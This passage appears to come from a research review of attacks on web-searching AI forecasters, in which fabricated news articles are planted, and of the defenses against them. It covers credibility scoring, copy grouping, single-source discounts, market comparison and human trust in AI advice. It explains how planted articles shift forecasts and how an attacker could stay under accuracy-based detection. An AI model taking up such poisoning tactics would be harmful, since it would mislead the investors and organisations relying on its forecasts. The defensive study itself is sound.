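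A larger problem is that the guarantee holds only if genuine pages almost always agree, and genuine articles often support different forecasts. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes that a majority of sources agree, which may not be true when a question has several valid answers.

An operator could avoid this by applying the method to questions of fact, such as whether Norvane has missed a lease payment. But most genuine articles about Norvane will not mention the payment. In the experiments, the system discarded any page from which the model answered "I don't know", so it would discard these articles and keep the planted one as the largest consistent set. To catch an invented event, a system has to treat missing coverage as evidence that the event did not happen.

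### Scoring documents by credibility

Other methods use an explicit credibility score. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the query by a reliability value for its type of source. For example, if blogs have a reliability of 0.3 and regulators 0.9, a regulator's notice with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.54 and ranks above a blog post with a similarity of 0.9, which scores 0.27.

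The method assumes the system already knows which type of source it is reading, so a false label would defeat it, just as one defeated the allow-list. An optional step passes some of a document's reliability to documents with similar content. This could help a good article from an unknown site, but it might equally help a planted article that closely resembles genuine news.

*ReliableRAG* (2026) tests two ways to score documents. In the ideal setting, Wikipedia documents automatically receive 10 and false ones receive 1, which shows the best result perfect scoring could give. In the realistic setting, a language model scores each document from 0 to 10. For recent news, the model has the same problem that Zhang and Stadie found with passage filters. It cannot tell from the text alone whether a surprising event happened.

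### Counting copies as one source

Grouping copies should prevent a forecaster from counting the same evidence several times, but deciding what counts as a copy is difficult. Two reports on Norvane raise the forecast from 15% to 82% if the second is certainly independent of the first, but only to 55% if it has an even chance of being a copy.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* points out that journalism's two-source rule counts independent sources, not publications. The paper's method likewise relies on the independence of reports rather than the reputation of outlets. Grouping all articles about the same event would be simpler, but it would merge real confirmations with copies. For example, two reporters who separately speak to Norvane's lenders would count as one source under that approach.

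Zhang and Stadie suggest treating near-duplicate articles as one source, which they expect would stop an attacker from gaining influence by planting copies. But grouping articles only by similar wording can miss those that describe the same invented event from different angles, because they may share little text. Chen and colleagues found that models are also poor at noticing when sources only seem independent.

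Text similarity is also an ambiguous warning sign. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) removes tightly related groups of passages, much as *GuardRAG* does. In tests on factual questions, this cut the success rate of a coordinated attack from 58% to 15%. A rival method that keeps the more consistent of two groups left the rate at 41%, because the group it kept was usually the attacker's. Yet ReliabilityRAG also keeps the largest consistent group, and it worked well when only a few pages were malicious. The text alone may not show whether agreement comes from many authors, which is reassuring, or from one, which is suspicious.

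Removing such groups can also make answers less accurate when nobody is attacking. For 80% of the questions where this happened, all the supporting evidence was in the group the filter removed. A forecaster could lose the only detailed coverage of Norvane's debts this way.

A better method would trace each report to its origin, using shared quotations, credits to a news agency and publication times. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) describes systems that keep one representative document from each group with a common source. It also offers a test of how well models handle reports that share a source, which compares their answers with the exact result from Bayes' rule at four levels of dependence. A similar test could show whether grouping reports by origin improves a forecaster's probabilities.

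### Discounting events that only one source reports

A forecaster can also learn from outlets that have not reported an event. In the Norvane example, where the chance of bankruptcy starts at 15%, suppose that one newspaper reports the missed payment while four others that cover the airline do not. Each of those four would stay silent with probability 0.5 if the bankruptcy were coming and 0.9 if not. The report multiplies the odds of bankruptcy by 5 and the silence multiplies them by (0.5/0.9)⁴ = 0.095, so the forecast falls from 15% to 8% despite the report.

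The forecast is higher in the first hour, when few newspapers would have the story even if it were true. Suppose each of the other four would have reported it by then with probability 0.1 if the bankruptcy were coming and 0.02 if not. Their silence is then only weak evidence against the bankruptcy, and the forecast is 39%. A rule for single-source events should therefore depend on how long other outlets have had to confirm the report.

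Zhang and Stadie propose such a rule for the AIA Forecaster's supervisor but have not tested it. The supervisor sometimes noticed that an event had only one source, but it had no instruction to act on this. Lu and Zhang's calibrated system had such an instruction, but they tested it only with five fabricated articles per question, so their results don't show whether the instruction helps against a single fabricated article.

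One way to apply the discount is to make two forecasts and weight them by the chance that the report is true:

forecast = P(true) × forecast if true + (1 − P(true)) × forecast if false.

Suppose Norvane has an 80% chance of bankruptcy if it missed the payment and a 30% chance if it did not. If the report has a 40% chance of being true, the forecast is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%.

This discount makes the forecast worse when the report is true. A forecast of *f* adds (*f* − *p*)² to the expected Brier score when the correct probability is *p*. The discounted forecast of 50% adds 0.09 if the report is true and 0.04 if it is false, while full trust adds nothing if it is true and 0.25 if it is false. The discount improves the average score only if more than 30% of such reports are false. In a reliable archive, where most single-source reports are accurate, this large a discount would make forecasts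 worse on average and give too little weight to the early reports that are most useful to a forecaster. A strict discount makes more sense when someone could profit from a false report or when the source is unverified.

### Comparing the forecast with a market or a crowd

Lu and Zhang also recommend monitoring forecasts against market prices or the average forecast of a crowd. They did not test this as a defense, but their published examples show how it might work. The table lists four of the questions on which fabricated articles had an especially large effect.

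| Question | Market price | Forecast from genuine news | Forecast with fabricated articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Tether become insolvent in 2025? | 9% | 15% | 95% |
| Will China lift its ban on Bitcoin by 30 June? | 1% | 15% | 85% |
| Will Nice win the French football league? | 1% | 25% | 85% |
| Will Denis Villeneuve's next film be related to *Dune*? | 83% | 95% | 15% |

An alarm set to go off when a forecast was more than 40 points from the price would have caught all four attacks, and no forecast from genuine news would have set it off. But a typical attack would be harder to catch. Five articles arguing for yes moved this system's forecasts by about 22 points on average, and its forecast for Nice from genuine news was already 24 points from the price.

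Comparing the forecast with the market price works better as an alarm than as a correction. Averaging the attacked Tether forecast with the market price would give 52%, which is still far too high. A large gap between the two could instead prompt the system to find out which article changed the forecast and whether anyone has confirmed it. The system could also watch for sudden changes, such as a 60-point jump in the forecast after one new article while the market price stays the same. In that case, either traders have missed something or the article is false.

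A true report that traders haven't yet seen would trigger the same alarm, so a forecaster that always deferred to the market could never add information to the price. The price can also be misleading if traders believed the same false report, as they briefly did with Litecoin. Many questions have no active market or crowd forecast, especially obscure ones, where planted text has the least competition.

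### Small outlets, other languages and paid press releases

Most ways of judging sources favor large, well-known publishers. Lu and Zhang's allow-list excluded about 8,600 of the 10,600 publishers in the archive because they published less, not because they were less accurate. The clean Brier score barely changed, from 0.250 to 0.248. This is only weak evidence that the excluded outlets had nothing to offer, because the system forecast better with no news at all, and many of its questions came from active markets that large outlets probably covered. A small newspaper may be the only outlet with a reporter covering a local election or a regional airline.

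Outlets in other languages face another disadvantage. The archive in that test contained only English articles. *Whose Facts Win?* also used only English text and partly American examples, and it warns that models may rank sources differently in other languages. An operator who relied on a model's own ranking of sources could undervalue a newspaper that is highly respected at home.

Giving unfamiliar outlets less weight would do less harm than excluding them. In the Norvane example, one report raises the forecast from 15% to 39% if there is a 5% chance that someone planted it, to 27% if the chance is 20%, and to 19% if the chance is 50%. The operator could give a small outlet more weight as its reports proved accurate, but would have to keep checking, because an attacker could buy an established site or slowly build up a good record.

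Established distributors can also carry false reports. Zhang and Stadie did not test an allow-list, but they note that it would admit the paid press-release services that their hypothetical attacker could use. Excluding these services would remove genuine company announcements, which are often the earliest evidence of a merger or a missed payment. A forecaster could instead treat a press release as a claim by the company it names, and give it little weight until that company's own website or a regulatory filing confirms it. Under that rule, the Litecoin announcement would have carried little weight without confirmation from Walmart.

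## What contaminated forecasts do to the decisions built on them

People who act on forecasts often judge a forecaster by its past accuracy. Planted articles can change many of these people's decisions without changing the forecaster's accuracy, because an invented event will sometimes happen to move a forecast closer to the real outcome.

### Why an accuracy record can miss an attack

Zhang and Stadie checked how often stocks moved in the direction their simpler systems had forecast, with and without the fabricated article in the model's input. Every article reported an event that had not happened, but the price later moved the way the article suggested on 96 of the 183 main questions. They repeated the test on 37 stocks from ForecastBench, with a 7-day and a 30-day question for each.

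| Questions | Correct direction, no attack | Correct direction, with the article |
|---|---|---|
| Main set, all 183 | 47.9% | 52.2% |
| Main set, article pointed the wrong way (87) | 50.4% | 14.9% |
| Main set, article pointed the right way (96) | 45.6% | 86.0% |
| ForecastBench stocks, all 74 | 54.8% | 56.3% |
| ForecastBench stocks, article pointed the wrong way (38) | 51.2% | 26.7% |
| ForecastBench stocks, article pointed the right way (36) | 58.5% | 87.6% |

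The overall changes, 4.3 and 1.5 percentage points, are both well within what chance could produce, but they combine two large effects that cancel out. The attacked forecasts were mostly right when the attacker had guessed right and mostly wrong otherwise.

If a share *q* of the articles point the right way, the figures for the main set give

accuracy under attack = 0.86*q* + 0.15(1 − *q*).

An attacker who pushes toward the right outcome half the time leaves the forecaster about 50% accurate, slightly above the 48% it had before. One who always pushes toward the wrong outcome lowers accuracy to 15%, but would need to know the outcome in advance. For example, an executive who knows that strong results are coming might plant bad news to buy shares cheaply.

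A trader who gains $100 on each correct forecast and loses $100 on each wrong one breaks even at 50% accuracy and loses an average of $70 a trade at 15%. If the attacker is only guessing, the trader's gains and losses may balance out, but the attacker is still choosing the trader's positions.

An informed attacker could also avoid detection by targeting only a small share of a forecaster's questions. If 5% of the questions have an article pointing to the wrong answer, overall accuracy falls by about 1.8 points. With accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is larger than that drop until the operator has scored about 3,000 forecasts.

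Zhang and Stadie conclude that operators should look for attacks by checking the retrieved passages rather than the accuracy of the forecasts. On the ForecastBench stocks, passage filtering removed the 25-point loss seen when the article supported the wrong answer.

### When the average does reveal the damage

In Lu and Zhang's experiment, five fabricated articles arguing for yes worsened the calibrated system's Brier score from 0.184 to 0.432. The main difference from the stock questions is that only 15% of these questions resolved yes, so the articles argued for the wrong answer 85% of the time.

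If an attack moves a forecast *f* by an amount *d*, and the outcome is *o*, the squared error changes by

*d*² + 2*d*(*f* − *o*).

The calibrated system's average forecast was 0.39, the average outcome was 0.15, and the articles arguing for yes raised the forecasts by 0.29 on average. From these averages, the formula gives an increase of 0.22, close to the measured 0.25. Articles arguing for no lowered the forecasts by 0.077. The formula gives an improvement of 0.03 for that shift, but the measured improvement was 0.007. The measured results were slightly worse than the formula's in both cases, probably because the size of the shift varied between questions.

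Lu and Zhang also tested articles that opposed the system's forecast. This kind of attack does more damage to a better forecaster. If the forecaster is right on 80% of questions, an attacker who always takes the other side is right on only 20%. If it does no better than a coin toss, as on the stock questions, the attacker is right about half the time and the average barely changes.

Articles that opposed the forecast, however, did less damage (a Brier score of 0.372) than articles that always argued for yes. When the system wrongly leaned toward yes, the opposing articles pushed it toward no, which was the correct answer to most questions. So the low share of questions that resolved yes seems to explain more of the loss than the choice of target does.

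An accuracy record is a poor way to detect contamination on questions with nearly even odds. On questions about unlikely events, an operator would probably notice a large campaign of articles arguing for yes, but only after enough of the questions had resolved, and could easily miss a campaign arguing for no.

### Why urgent decisions are more exposed

A fabricated article had less effect on forecasts that looked further ahead. On the ForecastBench stocks, the single-search systems reversed 72% of opposed forecasts about the next 7 days and 54% of those about the next 30 days. The rate fell from 53% to 38% in the copy of the AIA Forecaster and from 95% to 39% in the copy of xAI's Grok system. All the systems showed this decline, but its size is uncertain because there were only 37 stocks. One likely reason for the decline is that a single event can dominate a stock's price movement over a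 week, while other news has time to affect the price over a month.

The test varied the forecast horizon but not how long the article had been online, so it does not show that a planted article loses influence as it ages.

People tend to use short-term forecasts for decisions they must make quickly, which leaves little time for a denial to appear. Litecoin's price lost most of its false gain within 37 minutes of its peak, so a trader who could wait an hour would have avoided the mistake made by one whose system bought within seconds. Wide search does not prevent this, since the copies of the two leading systems found the article in 95% of the 7-day runs when they searched for themselves.

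### How far people follow AI advice

A misleading forecast does harm only if somebody acts on it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people made numerical forecasts about city services, saw a recommendation and then revised their forecasts. They gave AI advice a weight of 0.55 to 0.65, about the same as advice from a human expert (0.55). When they saw recommendations from two AI sources, they put only about a third of the weight on their own first estimate.

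Suppose an analyst gives Norvane a 30% chance of bankruptcy, and an AI forecaster that has read a false report gives it 80%. If the analyst gives the AI forecast a weight of 0.6, their estimate rises to 60%. If two AI forecasters have read the same report and both give 80%, the analyst's estimate rises to about 63%, and the analyst may feel more confident because the two forecasts agree.

Wrong advice also makes people less accurate. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct answers to a quiz that included some forecasting questions. People working alone got 70% right. They got 82% right when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer and 55% when it argued for the wrong one. Those two figures average 69%, so the overall score alone would suggest that the AI had almost no effect.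 Participants knew that the advice might be unhelpful.

People can learn to ignore a bad adviser, but they seem to need prompt feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed a series of reasoning questions with a language model. When the students learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently correct assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the correct one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time.

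Even feedback did not fully protect students when they were unsure. In the first experiment, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of students to change a low-confidence answer on the fifth question, compared with about 40% expected by chance. The students noticed that the assistant was often wrong, but they rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely. Someone using a contaminated forecaster might likewise blame the model and never look for a planted article.

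Feedback on forecasts is especially poor. The outcome may come months later, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the forecast was reasonable, since one in five events given an 80% chance should not happen even if the forecasts are sound.

It is less clear that people trust advice more because it comes from an AI. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, but the humans and the AI wrote their own arguments. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) presents data from an earlier experiment that changed only whether the same advice was labeled as coming from a human or an AI. People responded similarly to both labels, so the AI's advantage in the first experiment may come from how it argues.

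In the quiz and in Jones and colleagues' conversations, the AI was told to argue for a particular answer, and most of the questions had known answers. An AI forecaster that has read a false report may give a fluent argument for a wrong number without intending to mislead anyone. None of the experiments tested how people respond to a forecast based on planted news.

### Citations that few people open

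Citations let readers check an AI report, but they may also reassure people who never open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, either because they found problems or because distrustful people check more. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a randomized experiment on a representative American sample, also found that links made people trust AI search more, even when the links were wrong or did not exist.

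In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded how 12 students used the references in answers from nine AI systems. Although the students had been asked to judge whether the answers were accurate, click and hover rates on the references stayed below 25% for every system. ChatGPT had the highest click rate, at about 12%. The sample is tiny, but people reading an answer for their own purposes might well check even less.

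Opening the link would not necessarily expose a planted article. In the citation experiments, a careful reader could see that a random source had nothing to do with the answer. But the AI may have accurately summarized a fabricated report that Norvane missed a lease payment, so the reader also has to ask who published the report and whether anyone else has confirmed its claim.

### Investors, companies and governments

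*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) cites figures showing that 19% of retail investors in 13 countries, and 30% in the United States, use AI tools to choose or change investments. In its own experiment, seven models kept warning about fraudulent investments even when the customer seemed eager to believe in them. That is encouraging for detecting scams with visible flaws, such as impossible returns, but a plausible false report about a real company has no such flaw for the model to find.

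*AI Financial Advice* (2026) describes early evidence from an AI-powered investment adviser. Clients acted on its recommendations, and those who intervened more had worse risk-adjusted returns. Clients who intervene may differ in other ways, so intervening may not have caused the worse returns. But the finding suggests that telling people to overrule an AI whenever they have doubts could cost them money when its forecasts aren't contaminated.

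*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) found that stock recommendations from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity sometimes relied on outdated or invented information. Using official company filings made the forecasts more accurate. Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, published the paper as research, not as official guidance to investors. Filings are harder to fake than news, but they can be faked, as the false offer for Avon showed.

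Institutions use search-based forecasters too. According to Zhang and Stadie, the developers of the AIA Forecaster and the Grok system both run them in production. An investment firm developed the AIA Forecaster, so errors in its forecasts could affect much larger sums than a private investor has at stake.

Governments also run forecasting programs. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) mentions Britain's Cosmic Bazaar and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which advises the American government. Both grew out of tournaments in which people submitted probabilities, so they are not examples of web-searching AI. They could provide a separate human forecast to compare with an AI one, as long as their members have not all consulted the same AI tools.

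### Finding the passage that decided the forecast

A user can check a forecast more easily if the system shows which passage influenced it most. Zhang and Stadie proposed this but did not test it as a defense. In their attacks, the forecasts' explanations usually named the invented event as the reason, so reading them would often be enough to find it. But explanations are not always complete, as Sarfati and colleagues found with genuine articles.

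Removing each passage in turn and forecasting again is more reliable than asking the model for its reasons. For a single-search system at about 0.3 cents per forecast, testing five passages adds about 1.5 cents. Repeating a 26-cent AIA forecast twenty times adds about $5. The method can fail when several planted articles report the same event, because removing one leaves the others in place. The system should therefore also forecast with all the articles about an event removed together.

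Showing people the passage may not change what they do. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and whether offenders would be rearrested, with help from an AI model. Adding AI-written analysis made no significant difference to their accuracy or to how often they followed the model's wrong predictions. An organization could instead require someone to confirm the deciding event before acting, though nobody has tested that rule on contaminated forecasts.

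### Forecasting with and without the newest article

A less demanding check compares the forecast with one that leaves out the newest article. If Norvane's forecast is 25% without this morning's report and 80% with it, the decision depends on whether that report is true. Lu and Zhang, and separately Zhang and Stadie, compared runs with and without attacks to measure the attacks' effects, but neither pair tested whether the comparison could be used to detect an attack.

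A user who compares two single forecasts could easily mistake random variation for the effect of an article, because 18% of a single-search system's decisions on stock questions change when the system is simply run again. Taking the median of eight forecasts halves that rate but requires eight times as many model calls.

Most articles that change a decision will also be true. In the stock tests, a fabricated article changed 64% of decisions and a genuine one changed 22%. If one new article in a hundred is fabricated, the share of decision-changing articles that are fabricated is

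0.64 × 0.01 / (0.64 × 0.01 + 0.22 × 0.99) = 3%.

The comparison is useful for choosing which article to verify, but discarding an article just because it changed the forecast would be a mistake.

### Waiting for a second source

Waiting for independent confirmation costs time when the report is true and prevents a mistake when it is false. Let *G* be the loss from waiting if the report is true, *L* the loss from acting if it is false, and *t* the chance that it is true. Waiting is better when

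*t* < *L* / (*L* + *G*).

Suppose a fuel supplier would lose $100,000 by giving Norvane one more day of credit if the bankruptcy is real, and $300,000 of future business by cutting Norvane off if it is healthy. The supplier should then wait unless the bankruptcy report is more than 75% likely to be true. If the two losses were swapped, it should cut off credit when that probability is above 25%. This assumes that a day is long enough to find out whether the report is true, which it may not be for a small company that few journalists cover.

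Zhang and Stadie propose a rule for single-source events, but it is untested. It could not depend on the supervisor's remarks about weak sourcing, because these appeared in fewer than a third of attacked runs. The system would need to count independent sources every time. An organization could also delay only the part of a decision that it cannot reverse. For example, the fuel supplier could call Norvane's lenders immediately and leave the credit line open until they reply.

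### Keeping an independent forecast

A second forecast is most useful if it does not depend on the same sources as the first. Another AI model is not very independent, because different models make similar errors and may find the same article. Where an active market exists, its price can serve as the second forecast. Otherwise, an organization may have to pay for human forecasts.

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a way to reduce the number of human decisions needed. A person and an AI decide separately. If they agree, their decision stands; otherwise, a second person chooses. On six existing sets of decisions, including two on geopolitical forecasting, this was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions.

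Berger and colleagues did not test the method under attack, but its accuracy can be estimated. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The method is then right about 85% of the time, compared with 78% for three people voting. If a planted article makes the AI choose the wrong answer, both people have to be right to overrule it, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. In those cases, following the AI alone would always be wrong, while asking one person and ignoring the AI would be right 70% of the time. Under these assumptions, the method is still more accurate overall than three people voting unless attacks succeed on more than about 18% of decisions.

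People need to make their own forecasts before they see the AI's. Otherwise, judging by the weights Liu and Sinchaisri measured, their forecasts would move more than halfway toward the AI's. They also need to avoid relying on the same unconfirmed report as the AI.

It is hard to know how independent of AI human forecasts still are. Spiro tested whether AI errors had spread to the community forecasts on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. He found no clear influence, but the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. The later forecasts were also made soon after the start of February 2023, when few people had been using ChatGPT for long, so they are weak evidence about forecasters in 2026.

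Showing the AI the human forecast would make that forecast a weaker check on the AI's answer and might not improve the answer. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found no measurable benefit from showing models the current human forecast when they judged how new information should change a probability. An organization can keep the human forecast or market price out of the AI's instructions and compare it with the AI's forecast only after both are final.
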